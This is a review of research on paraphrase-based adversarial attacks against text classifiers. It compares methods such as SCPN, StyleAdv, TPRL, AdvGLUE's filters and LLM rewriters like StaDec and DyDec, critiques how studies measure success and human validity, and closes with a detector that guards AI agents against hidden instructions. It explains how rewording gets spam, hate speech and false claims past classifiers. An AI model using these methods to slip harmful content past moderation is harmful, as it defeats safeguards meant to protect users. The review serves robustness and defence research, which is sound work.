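Kassem and Saad tested five classifiers on film reviews (with two and with five sentiment classes), AG's News, offensive tweets, and posts from a white supremacist forum. The first figure in each cell is the classifier's accuracy on the texts from that attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The second is its accuracy after retraining on that attack's paraphrases. "Untargeted" is the FLAN-T5 paraphraser without reinforcement learning.

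| Victim classifier | SCPN | StyleAdv | Untargeted | TPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 69.4% → 68.7% | 30.6% → 54.3% | 64.4% → 66.2% | 34.8% → 42.3% |
| BERT-large | 70.9% → 68.0% | 30.0% → 51.7% | 64.9% → 64.4% | 41.5% → 44.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 95.5% → 74.0% | 29.3% → 57.4% | 67.5% → 67.3% | 37.3% → 43.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 82.5% → 75.6% | 28.0% → 52.3% | 89.8% → 90.2% | 40.3% → 49.2% |
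| DeBERTa-v3-large | 74.8% → 75.0% | 36.8% → 45.3% | 63.4% → 64.8% | 34.7% → 47.8% |

TPRL trains the same paraphraser with reinforcement learning, which lowered BERT-base's accuracy on the paraphrases from 64.4% to 34.8%. StyleAdv, which picks the best of up to fifty restyled versions, was a stronger attack than TPRL against four of the five classifiers.

Human ratings favour TPRL, however. Three annotators rated 100 adversarial examples from the two-class film reviews and judged 72% of TPRL's 36 examples valid, compared with 51.5% of SCPN's 33 and 32.2% of StyleAdv's 31. TPRL's lead over StyleAdv is too large to be chance, but with samples this small, its lead over SCPN could be chance. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, had found StyleAdv slightly more valid than SCPN. If the ratings also hold for the other datasets, about 47% of TPRL's texts against BERT-base are both misclassified and valid,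 compared with about 22% of StyleAdv's.

It is also unclear what the annotators judged. According to the main text, they decided whether the paraphrase's sentiment matched the original's, but according to the instructions in the appendix, they decided whether the two sentences had the same meaning, fully or partially. A pair can pass either test and fail the other. Kassem and Saad did not have the untargeted paraphrases rated, so we can't tell from their experiment whether reinforcement learning lowered validity, as it seems to have done for Roth and colleagues.

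The automatic measures suggest some loss of meaning. TPRL's average cosine similarity to the originals was 71% to 74%, below the untargeted paraphraser's 77% to 78% for four of the five classifiers. Its MI was around 90%, but MI was part of its reward, so it isn't an independent check. Kassem and Saad attribute the low cosine scores to flaws in the measure, but the scores are equally consistent with a paraphraser that has learned to score well on the inference model without preserving meaning as well. Fluency did not show a similar loss. A grammar classifier accepted 86% to 87% of TPRL's texts, at least as many as for the untargeted paraphraser, compared with about 50% for SCPN and 57% for StyleAdv.

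Some of the printed examples are faithful paraphrases, while others seriously change the meaning. One review praises *The Bourne Identity* for proving that "a fresh take is always possible". In TPRL's version, the film proves that "you dont need to reinvent the wheel", which is still praise but for nearly the opposite quality. In an example from the hate-speech data, the original describes two ethnic groups as "the real problem". The paraphrase ends at "were the ones", before completing the accusation, so a reader may no longer be sure how to label it.

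### What retraining on the paraphrases achieves

Kassem and Saad designed TPRL mainly to improve classifiers. They paraphrase the training data, discard paraphrases with an MI below 0.5, add the rest to the training data and train a new classifier. A truncated sentence can pass this filter because MI averages the inference probabilities in both directions, and 0.99 in one direction and 0.05 in the other average 0.52.

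Classifiers retrained on TPRL's paraphrases labelled 3 to 13 percentage points more of TPRL's texts correctly, but still got more than half of them wrong. Retraining on StyleAdv's paraphrases gave much larger gains on StyleAdv's texts, about 21 points on average, but tended to reduce accuracy on ordinary text. On two-class film reviews, BERT-base's accuracy fell from 90.9% to 87.9% after retraining on StyleAdv's paraphrases and rose to 91.2% after retraining on TPRL's.

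TPRL raised accuracy on the original test sets in 19 of the 23 combinations of classifier and dataset that Kassem and Saad report. Most of the gains were below 1.5 points, and they may be partly due to chance because each classifier used a single random seed. TPRL seems to avoid the loss of accuracy that Huang and Chang found with SynPG, probably in part because it adds little text and filters what it adds. In the two-class film-review data, it added an average of 359 sentences to the original 6,920.

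Some comparisons with the older attacks are less informative than they look. RoBERTa-large scored 49.91% on two-class sentiment and 23.07% on five-class sentiment whether it was retrained on SCPN's or StyleAdv's paraphrases. Identical scores near chance suggest that the classifier failed to train and gave every text the same label. A score of 72.09% recurs in the same way on offensive tweets. It also appears once with TPRL's own paraphrases, when Kassem and Saad use them to retrain a classifier other than the one TPRL had attacked.

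### Where the two experiments agree

In both studies, reinforcement learning makes a paraphraser much better at flipping labels, but people reject a substantial share of the paraphrases it produces. The validity figures, 59% and 72%, are compatible given the small samples, although the tasks and questions differed. Training was also unreliable in both studies. Roth and colleagues report large differences between random seeds, and TPRL never learned a useful attack against BERT-base on hate speech.

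Both studies also show signs that the paraphraser learns generally useful tricks more than the weak spots of one classifier. Roth and colleagues saw the same phrases recur across sentences. Kassem and Saad retrained classifiers on paraphrases that TPRL had developed against other classifiers, and most still improved. BERT-large reached 92.6% accuracy on two-class film reviews with paraphrases aimed at itself and 93.2% with those aimed at RoBERTa-base or DeBERTa. Kassem and Saad conclude that the attack is universal. But they measured accuracy after retraining, not whether the paraphrases fooled the second classifier, so the improvement may come only from the additional training text.

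Maciąg found that trained attacks collapse to a narrow range of rewrites because their rewards do not encourage variety, and this makes the rewrites less useful for retraining. Maciąg suggests alternating between training the attacker and training the classifier, so that a strategy stops earning a reward once the classifier has learned to resist it. This requires filtering out bad paraphrases and balancing adversarial text with ordinary text, or the classifier learns from wrong labels.

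## How many flips survive human checking: AdvGLUE and related studies

The human checks described so far used small samples and asked annotators different questions, so their validity figures are hard to compare. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) put SCPN and seven other automatic attacks through the same procedure to build AdvGLUE, a test set of adversarial examples whose labels people agree on.

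The original texts come from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks. Wang and colleagues used the film reviews of SST-2, the inference tasks MNLI and RTE, and two question tasks, QNLI and QQP. In QNLI, the classifier decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in QQP, it decides whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. They took all 872 development examples of SST-2, all 277 of RTE, and 1,000 from each of the three larger tasks. For SCPN, they used the released models and the ten most frequent templates.

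### Four filters

Every flip had to pass four filters, two automatic and two human:

1. **Transfer.** The attacks targeted three models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. A flip found against one of them also had to fool the other two.
2. **Fidelity.** A word-level attack could change at most 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, Wang and colleagues kept the rewrites with the highest BERTScore similarity to their originals, but they give no cut-off.
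3. **Consensus.** Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example, and at least four had to choose the same label. Workers qualified by labelling at least 85% of 20 practice examples correctly.
4. **Label.** The majority label had to be the original's.

The human filters together require at least four of five people to choose the original label. The transfer filter, which does not check validity, discards even a perfect paraphrase if it fools only BERT, because Wang and colleagues wanted examples that expose weaknesses shared by several models.

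The table shows SCPN's success rate before and after filtering, then the share of flips that the filters removed for SCPN and four other attacks. TextBugger adds typos, and T3 uses the victim model's gradients to alter a sentence's internal representation.

| Task | SCPN success, before | SCPN success, after | Removed: SCPN | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | TextBugger | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
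| SST-2 | 65.4% | 6.9% | 89.5% | 90.6% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 89.3% |
| MNLI | 87.7% | 6.8% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 96.1% | 87.1% | 96.3% |
| RTE | 88.5% | 8.3% | 90.6% | 89.2% | 92.2% | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| QNLI | 67.4% | 3.9% | 94.2% | 95.9% | 95.8% | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| QQP | 44.4% | 1.5% | 96.6% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 89.9% | 97.0% |

SCPN lost about as many flips as the word-level attacks. TextBugger did best on three of the five tasks, probably because readers can still recover the original word from a misspelling.

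### Most rejected flips never reached a human reader

Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of adversarial examples either change the original meaning or also mislead the annotators. Their breakdown of the five word-level attacks does not support this. The figures below are averages, given as percentages of all flips, except the last column, which is calculated from the others.

| Task | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | No consensus | Label changed | Survived | Survivors among those people read |
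|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 | 47% |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 29% |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 | 42% |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 30% |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 32% |

The automatic filters removed 77% to 85% of the flips before anybody read them. Annotators removed another 10% to 14% of the original flips, which was between 50% and 71% of the examples they saw. That is a high rejection rate, but it does not show that 90% of flips are invalid, because most were removed by the filters and never read.

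Wang and colleagues give no such breakdown for SCPN. SCPN's fidelity filter also worked differently, so the averages for word-level attacks may not apply to it. The best evidence of how people read SCPN's flips is Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement between annotators and is 0 at chance level and 1 when everyone agrees. On SST-2, kappa was 0.29 for SCPN's flips before the human filters and 0.74 for ordinary sentences. If both labels were equally common, two annotators chose the same label for about 65% of the flips and 87% of the ordinary sentences. The gap in kappa was widest on QNLI (0.12 against 0.68) and narrowest on RTE (0.43 against 0.60).

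Some examples would have failed the human filters without any attack. By majority vote, qualified workers matched the official label on 95% of unaltered SST-2 sentences but only 85% of unaltered MNLI pairs, so at least 15% of unaltered MNLI pairs would probably fail. Wang and colleagues did not mix unaltered texts into the filtering stage, so we can't subtract this loss from the attacks' results.

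### Why 77% and 10% can both be right

In SCPN's paper, people judged about 77% of its flips on film reviews valid, whereas only 10.5% of its SST-2 flips entered AdvGLUE. Most of the difference could arise because the 77% is a share of the flips that people read, while the 10.5% is a share of all flips. If 77% of the flips that reached AdvGLUE's annotators were valid, the automatic filters must have removed about 86% of the total, somewhat more than the 78% they removed from word-level attacks on the same task. If the filters removed 78% of SCPN's flips too, people accepted about 47% of those they read.

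AdvGLUE also reduces the effect of lucky guesses by requiring at least four of five annotators to pick the right label. If all five guess on a meaningless review, this happens only 19% of the time. In the earlier example where half of SCPN's flips were meaningless, AdvGLUE's rule would lower measured validity from 75% to 59%. On MNLI, which has three labels, a meaningless pair would pass less than 5% of the time.

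The two experiments also selected different flips. Iyyer and colleagues attacked one LSTM classifier, while AdvGLUE's examples had to fool three stronger models. A paraphrase that turns praise into criticism will tend to change any competent classifier's label, whereas one that preserves the meaning may fool only one classifier. The transfer filter therefore probably raises the share of invalid flips, and the fidelity filter should lower it. AdvGLUE neither confirms nor refutes the 77%, and its results for the other tasks have no direct counterpart in the SCPN paper.

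The 6.9% success rate after filtering approximates the share of originals with a valid flip, which most studies leave out, though it counts only flips that fool all three models. It is far below the 32% estimated earlier for SCPN against the LSTM.

### Scores on the examples that survived

AdvGLUE groups examples from SCPN, T3 and AdvFever (a set of handwritten rewriting rules) as "syntactic" and reports their scores together. Most of the group's 672 test examples must come from SCPN and T3, because AdvFever's rules produced few flips. The table gives accuracy in percent and, for comparison, includes a group of TextFooler's synonym swaps and a group of irrelevant additions such as web links.

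| Model | Ordinary GLUE | Synonym swaps | Syntactic rewrites | Irrelevant additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 85.8 | 42.0 | 44.9 | 24.2 |
| ELECTRA (large) | 93.2 | 43.1 | 43.5 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa (large) | 91.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 41.9 |
| T5 (large) | 90.4 | 60.0 | 50.5 | 42.2 |
| ALBERT (XXL) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 63.8 | 49.1 |
| DeBERTa (large) | 92.7 | 65.1 | 57.4 | 47.2 |

Four of the six models did worse on syntactic rewrites than on synonym swaps. ELECTRA had the lowest score on the rewrites although none of the attacks had targeted it, so the examples exploit more than quirks of BERT and RoBERTa. But these examples had already fooled three classifiers, so a score of 50% does not mean that half of all valid paraphrases fool RoBERTa.

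Some of the examples that passed human checking look doubtful. One published syntactic example from QQP starts with the questions "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?", which differ in meaning. The attack rewrote the first as "You can learn MMA at 24?", and the classifier labelled the two questions equivalent. That label was correct, because the rewrite had changed the age to 24. It is unclear how this example passed a check in which at least four of five people should have rejected it.

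The filters do not test grammar either. An AdvFever rewrite of a negative review begins "There exists a lot more fun than the film", which is barely English. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept such examples if annotators agreed on the label. A valid flip in AdvGLUE is therefore a sentence that kept its label but may not read well.

Later studies have applied AdvGLUE to newer models. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on it, but its main accuracy figures average over the attack methods, so they don't isolate the effect of SCPN. The adversarial leaderboard of *aiXamine* (2026) includes DeepSeek-R1 and models from the Qwen3.5 family. The first five scores for each model are probably AdvGLUE scores, one for each task, because they correspond to whole numbers of correct answers on sets the size of AdvGLUE's public development sets (83.95%, for example, is 68 out of 81). If so,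 DeepSeek-R1 scored between 64% and 91%, and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 between 67% and 87%.

These scores suggest progress since 2021, when DeBERTa averaged 61% on the hidden test set, but they come from different examples, which have been public for years and may have been in newer models' training data. The scores also don't isolate paraphrases, and the examples were selected to fool models from 2018 and 2019. A new SCPN attack on a current model could give a quite different result.

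### Stricter tests for word swaps

AdvGLUE applied its filters after the attacks had finished. Morris and colleagues instead built stricter tests into an attack, so it could search for another flip whenever a candidate failed. They started with TextFooler and asked people to rate their agreement that its changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 3.28, below the 4 they required.

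Their stricter version, TFAdjusted, raises the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9. It also requires a similarity of 0.98 between sentence embeddings and rejects any swap that adds an error detected by LanguageTool. The table shows the success rates against BERT on three sets of reviews, with the effect of removing one test at a time.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
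|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the word test | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence test | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar test | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |

The stricter attack produced much less altered text, but the quality was better. The average rating for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. On Rotten Tomatoes, people could tell altered reviews from real ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

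Strict thresholds also reject sound substitutions, so the fall from over 80% to under 20% doesn't measure how many flips were valid. The figures also can't predict how SCPN would fare, because the word test caused most of the fall and has no counterpart in whole-sentence paraphrasing, where a word in the original may have no single replacement. The grammar test lowered the success rate of TextFooler's successor by about a point, but it could lower SCPN's much more, since people found around a fifth of SCPN's ordinary output ungrammatical. A sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 would probably reject most real restructurings. Morris and colleagues left open how BERT would cope with paraphrase attacks that rigorously preserve meaning and grammar.

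Their warning about comparisons does apply to paraphrase attacks. TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than an older attack that uses a genetic algorithm. When both searches ran under the same tests, the genetic algorithm succeeded more often, by 95.0% to 91.1% under lenient tests and 12.0% to 10.6% under strict ones, though it needed over 40 times as many queries. TextFooler's apparent lead came from looser rules. Ranking paraphrase attacks by their published success rates could give the wrong order for the same reason.

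Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that most evaluations of word-based attacks ignore whether readers would notice the changes, or test this only in limited settings. A successful attack may therefore pose no threat to a system whose inputs people check.

### How a similarity score can get it backwards

The simplest sentence encoders average the embeddings of the words. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that all embeddings have the same length and that those of different words are at right angles. Removing one word from a sentence of n different words then gives a cosine similarity of

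√((n − 1) / n).

Removing "not" from the seven-word sentence "The film is not worth your time" reverses its meaning, but the new sentence still has a similarity of √(6/7), or 0.93, to the original. In a 39-word text, about the length of an average AG's News item, removing a "not" leaves a similarity of 0.987, which would exceed even a threshold of 0.98.

"Nobody should bother with this movie" is a reasonable paraphrase of the original but shares no words with it. If "film" and "movie" have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs are unrelated, the score is 0.8 / √(7 × 6), or 0.12. Real embeddings would give a higher score because more of the words are related. Still, a threshold low enough to accept the paraphrase would also accept the sentence with the missing "not".

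Newer encoders reduce the problem by taking context into account, but they do not eliminate it. S2B2's similarity penalty uses BERTScore recall, under which most words still match perfectly when "not" is removed. Versions of BERTScore that give more weight to rare words make this worse, because "not" is one of the most common words in English.

AdvGLUE's annotators could reject a sentence that had lost a negation but still passed the BERTScore filter. They never saw restructured sentences that kept their meaning but were ranked too low by BERTScore, so they could not restore them.

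### Scores tested against people

You and Lowd (2025), in *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison*, compared automatic measures with human ratings for ten ways of altering film reviews. They study tampering with a classifier's training data, but the comparison applies to paraphrases in general. They used texts that a classifier was likely to get wrong, so the sample resembles the flips an attack produces more than a generator's ordinary output.

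Seven students labelled the sentiment of the texts and rated how well other samples preserved the meaning. The table compares rewrites that change the syntax with plain paraphrases by the large language model Llama 3. ParaScore measures paraphrase quality automatically.

| Measure | Syntactic rewrites | Llama 3 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| ParaScore | 0.911 | 0.913 |
| Sentence-embedding similarity | 0.690 | 0.647 |
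| Human rating of meaning (1 to 5) | 2.10 | 3.91 |
| Texts whose label people confirmed | 17.7% | 100% |

ParaScore gave the syntactic rewrites and the language model's paraphrases almost equal scores, and the sentence encoder scored the syntactic rewrites higher, but people strongly preferred the language model's paraphrases. One syntactic rewrite turned "routine, harmless diversion and little else" into "If it's routine, it's not there." Perplexity did not reveal the problem either, because it fell by an average of 197 compared with the originals, which would normally indicate better fluency.

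The label figures are less reliable than the ratings of meaning. Each method had only 20 texts for labelling, and You and Lowd excluded those with missing answers, so 17.7% is probably three out of 17. Llama 3 also had an advantage on this measure because its instructions told it which sentiment to express.

Across all ten methods, the average scores of both automatic measures are almost unrelated to the average human rating of meaning, with rank correlations of about 0.02 for ParaScore and 0.07 for the sentence encoder. The encoder's correlation rises to about 0.9 if we leave out the syntactic rewrites and a method that inserts an irrelevant phrase. The remaining eight methods all use Llama 3. Several of their ratings are nearly equal, so the exact figure means little, but it suggests that an encoder can rank fluent rewrites from one generator and still fail badly when comparing different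 kinds of generator. An encoder threshold that works for Llama 3's paraphrases needs a new human check before it is reused for template-based ones.

### Language models as judges

A large language model can compare both sentences and judge whether they mean the same thing, as an annotator would. It can in principle detect a lost negation and accept a complete change of wording. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks image-segmentation systems with paraphrased instructions, combines a similarity threshold with scores from a language model, but describes the reliability of such scores as an open question.

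*perturber* (2026) presents a service that rewrites text while trying to preserve its meaning. In its evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B judges 313 pairs of texts. This model is different from and stronger than the one that produces the rewrites, which reduces the risk of shared blind spots. The evaluation also measures edit distance, the number of character changes between two texts, because near copies could also produce a high approval rate.

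The judge answers three times for each pair, but at temperature zero, where a language model almost always repeats its most probable answer, so the three answers are not equivalent to those of three annotators, who can disagree. The judge also gave low marks to texts with altered characters, although *perturber* says readers can still understand them. Its approval rate may therefore understate how many misspelled texts are valid, and its error rate on restructured sentences is unknown.

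To find that error rate, researchers would have to compare the judge with people on actual flips, not just ordinary paraphrases. Suppose a judge approves 10% of bad paraphrases and rejects no sound ones. In the first section's example, with 100 invalid flips and 40 valid ones, it would approve 50 flips, 10 of them (20%) invalid. The share would be higher if the attack used the same judge as a filter during its search, because it could keep trying candidates until a bad one passed.

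## Large language models as the paraphrase generator

A prompted language model needs neither a template nor a set of paraphrase pairs. The attacker describes the rewrite in words, such as "simpler" or "more formal", and can ask for another version if the first one fails. The attacker doesn't retrain the model, whereas Roth and colleagues and others trained their paraphrasers against a classifier. The model's output is usually good English, so grammar filters reject little of it. Whether a fluent rewrite that flips the label still means the same thing is an open question.

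### StaDec and DyDec

In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) attack language models that classify text from a written instruction, without training for the task. The attacker sees only the predicted label. In both of their attacks, a language model rewrites the text, the victim classifies the rewrite, and a similarity checker (also a language model) scores its closeness to the original from 1 to 10. If the label has not changed or the score is too low, the attack repeats these steps, for up to eight rounds.

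Static Deceptor (StaDec) gives the rewriting model the same general instructions each time, along with feedback on whether its last attempt failed to change the label or was not similar enough to the original. Dynamic Deceptor (DyDec) first has a language model explain why the text probably received its label, then turns that explanation into instructions for that text and revises them after each failure. With GPT-4o, StaDec costs about 1.5 cents per text and DyDec about 7 cents.

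The victims were GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, two models from 2024. Sultana and colleagues took 100 texts from each of four collections (spam text messages, hateful or offensive tweets, severely toxic comments and blatantly false political statements) and 300 from a second spam collection. They attacked only texts that the victim had classified correctly. In the table of success rates, the same model is both attacker and victim.

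| Task | GPT-4o: StaDec | GPT-4o: DyDec | Llama: StaDec | Llama: DyDec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 25.3% | 51.5% | 74.0% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 44.1% | 47.4% | 75.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 92.0% | 96.8% | 89.7% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 75.0% | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| False political statements | 63.1% | 65.5% | 100% | 100% |

PromptAttack is an older method in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without such guidance. It flipped little more than 1% of the labels at best, so both victim models are quite robust to arbitrary rewording. With GPT-4o, DyDec's explanations doubled the success rate on text messages but added five points or less elsewhere. Many of DyDec's flips came in the first round, before any feedback. Most of the effect seems to come from telling the language model what the rewrite should no longer look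 like.

StaDec's lead on spam with Llama is misleading. Sultana and colleagues found that many of its rewrites were short fragments of the original that Llama's similarity checker still scored highly. The checker matters on other tasks too. When GPT-4o wrote and checked DyDec's attacks on Llama, their success rate fell from 100% to 61% on political statements and from 86% to 53% on toxic comments.

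### Rewrites that remove the offence

In one printed example, a tweet rates a woman from one to ten and refers to her with a slur. DyDec replaces the slur with "this person", and the victim classifier no longer labels the tweet hateful or offensive. Most of the content remains, but the slur was a large part of what made the tweet offensive, so the new label may well be correct. The label depends partly on word choice, as it does when distinguishing Modern from Early Modern English.

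Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites of hateful and toxic texts seemed less aggressive than the originals. They had no independent annotators label the rewrites, so an unknown number of the flips behind the 96.8% on tweets may be invalid. With false statements, the problem is that a rewrite can make a new claim. In one original, a congressman was "responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. In the rewrite, he "supported" it, which could be true even though the original is false.

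Spam is a better test because a fraudulent advertisement is still spam when it is reworded politely. But the rewrites often replaced links, phone numbers and e-mail addresses with placeholders. Sultana and colleagues note that a real attacker could put these details back, but they don't report testing whether the victim model would then classify the message as spam.

GPT-4o's rewrites had average similarity scores between 0.46 and 0.65 on the four tasks with reported scores, and Llama's rewrites of tweets averaged only 0.10. Moraffah and Liu used the same encoder and reported scores between 0.44 and 0.58 for SCPN against BERT, though on other texts. Language models' rewrites are more fluent than SCPN's, but by this measure they are no closer to the originals.

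Sultana and colleagues object that the encoder is unreliable. It gives 0.82 to two sentences that call the same project a complete success and a complete failure, and only 0.29 to a spam rewrite that they consider successful. The score of 0.82 is clearly wrong, but 0.29 is more reasonable, because the original is a request to call a number for a "customer service announcement" and the rewrite is about changes to the billing of a monthly subscription. Both messages are spam, so the flip may be valid, but the rewrite is closer to a new message than to a paraphrase.

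DyDec's flips also worked on classifiers that were not used in the attack, at a rate of 100% for tweets. We would expect this if the classifiers shared a weakness, but also if the tweets were no longer hateful.

### Paraphrasing the text a second time

A defender can paraphrase every incoming text before classifying it, hoping the new wording undoes the attack. Against DyDec, this restored the correct label for 16% to 25% of the spam flips, but only 1% to 5% of the flips on tweets and toxic comments. For political statements, it restored 10% with GPT-4o and 1.5% with Llama. Results against StaDec were broadly similar, except that paraphrasing restored 40% of the flips on text messages with GPT-4o.

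Sultana and colleagues attribute the low figures for tweets and comments to the models' safety training, which makes them soften hateful language whenever they paraphrase. If so, the defence could also cause the classifier to miss hateful posts that nobody had altered. A simpler explanation is also possible: the attack may have already removed the offence, and a faithful paraphrase cannot bring it back.

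A perplexity filter, which flags unnatural text, worked even less well. When it wrongly flagged at most 1% of ordinary texts, it missed at least 91% of DyDec's rewrites on every task.

### A generator that flips labels in one direction

Rewording a personal story cannot change whether it is true, so a classifier of such stories is a cleaner target than a hate speech classifier, where rewording can change the correct label. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 and human volunteers attack a ModernBERT classifier that labels stories as truthful or deceptive with 78% accuracy. Both received the same instructions, had up to ten attempts per story, and saw the predicted label and the classifier's confidence after each attempt. They attacked only stories that the classifier had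 labelled correctly with at least 80% confidence.

Pfründer and colleagues also ran a control in which Llama paraphrased each story once, without any mention of deception.

| Attacker | Deceptive story labelled truthful | Truthful story labelled deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| People, up to ten attempts | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama, up to ten attempts | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama, first attempt only | 53.8% | 0.0% |
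| Llama, plain paraphrase | 35.4% | 0.8% |

Llama could hardly produce a text that the classifier labelled deceptive, even with ten attempts and feedback. The overall success rates don't show this weakness, because across both kinds of story Llama succeeded 54% of the time and people 52%. Llama's rewrites changed in much the same way whatever the goal. They used fewer words about thinking, and their reading difficulty rose by seven to nine US school grades, compared with two to four for people's rewrites. People used more words about thinking to make a story seem deceptive and fewer to make it seem truthful.

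A prompted model can in principle write any sentence, but its stylistic habits limit the search space. Pfründer and colleagues suspect that these habits come from training for helpfulness and honesty, but they did not test this. They also attacked only one classifier, and another might associate the same style with lying.

Over a third of the deceptive stories changed label after an ordinary paraphrase, so that part of the first-attempt success needs no adversarial instruction. The same control matters for other experiments. Sultana and colleagues attacked only harmful texts, and a model that tends to write politely would push all of them toward a harmless label, which is the attack's goal.

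Pfründer and colleagues checked meaning by having 349 people rate how realistically each text followed from a three-sentence summary of the original story. Llama's rewrites scored as well as the originals. The human rewrites scored worse, so the researchers excluded the 70 with the lowest ratings. The test can miss changed details, because a summary leaves most of them out. In a story about a day with a niece, for example, Llama dropped the time of the pick-up and added a remark about lasting memories. Llama also tended to shorten the texts, and the researchers had to exclude 52 of its 330 attacks because at least one rewrite in each was more than 20 words shorter than the original.

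### Smaller changes, and the missing comparison with SCPN

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, 2024) found that complete rewrites usually make poor adversarial examples because they change more than necessary, so their attack, TREPAT, breaks rewrites into parts. To get the rewrites, it splits a text into fragments, because small language models tend to omit parts of long sentences, and asks for rewrites of each one under six kinds of instruction, including simplification and a more or less formal style.

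One model paraphrased "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent" as "The recent surge in food prices has caused widespread unease". TREPAT splits this into three changes: "surge in", "has caused" and "unease". It tries all seven combinations of them and keeps the five that most reduce the classifier's confidence before adding further changes. It discards changes that only add or only delete words, because these often come from text that has moved elsewhere in the sentence. It therefore loses the reordering that SCPN specialised in. Przybyła and colleagues report that TREPAT beats word-level attacks when the attacker can make only a few queries, especially on long news articles.

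TREPAT's tests did not include SCPN, but *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports results for it in the same evaluation framework, BODEGA, which *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced. BODEGA multiplies three scores, for a changed label, similarity of meaning and similarity of characters. SCPN flipped between 38% and 92% of BERT's labels on five misinformation tasks, with about 12 queries per text. Its meaning scores were only 0.08 to 0.36, compared with 0.43 to 0.73 for BERT-Attack. The character score penalises restructuring even when the meaning is fully preserved, but that does not explain SCPN's low meaning scores. On the task with 92% success, the character score was 0.02, so almost none of the original text can have remained.

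No published experiment seems to have compared a prompted language model with SCPN or SynPG in attacks on the same victim classifier and had people check the flips. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) comes close. It uses language-model paraphrases, an informal style, back-translation and word-level changes as baselines on the same systems, but it has no syntactic generator. The human ratings that You and Lowd collected support the view that language models preserve meaning better than syntactic rewriting does, but they don't show which generator finds more valid flips.

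### Paraphrases and word swaps in Bangla

In *destroR*, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) compare types of attack on Bangla sentiment classifiers. Their generators are versions of BanglaT5 trained either to paraphrase Bangla or to translate between Bangla and English, not prompted chat models. They attacked five classifiers on four datasets and also ran two word-substitution attacks, TextFooler and BAE. The table shows average attack success rates after retraining the classifiers on three kinds of adversarial text.

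| Attack | Retrained on paraphrases | Retrained on back-translations | Retrained on all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the sentence-level attacks succeed less often because they preserve meaning more strictly. The number of attempts is at least as likely a reason, since the paraphrase and back-translation attacks submit one candidate per text, while TextFooler and BAE search through many substitutions.

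The experiment can't confirm the claim about meaning either. Ahmed and colleagues require a similarity score of at least 0.7 from a multilingual encoder, but their published algorithms for the two sentence-level attacks don't include this test, and no people rated the results. They acknowledge that one of the three successful paraphrases they print changed the meaning. Some back-translations returned the original sentence.

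A third attack by Ahmed and colleagues replaces important words with suggestions from a language model. It flipped 26% to 31% of one BanglaBERT classifier's labels in a preliminary test, but 0.2% in the main experiment. They attribute the low rate to the model that suggests the words, but both tests used the same one.

The effect of retraining is unknown because the main experiment has no results for classifiers that were not retrained. Among retrained classifiers, those that had seen every kind of attack did best, by a few points. Training on paraphrases protected slightly less against paraphrases than training on back-translations, though with a single random seed this could be chance. The choice of classifier made a larger difference. Paraphrases flipped 9.2% of labels for MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 18.9% for BanglishBERT.

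### Training on rewrites in seven styles

Language-model paraphrases can also strengthen a classifier. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik, 2026) presents CAD, a detector meant to protect AI agents from instructions that attackers may hide in web pages, e-mails and other outside text. CAD uses the user's request and the surrounding text to label each sentence as malicious or benign, then removes the malicious ones before the agent reads the rest.

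An attacker could reword an instruction to get past CAD. To prepare for this, Liu and colleagues had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash write three rewrites in each of seven styles for every distinct pair of document and hidden instruction. That makes 21 requested rewrites per pair, less any duplicates and unusable answers. The rewriting model received no feedback from the detector. They then trained the detector further with the loss

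L = α × L_rewrites + (1 − α) × L_original,

where α sets how much the rewrites count.

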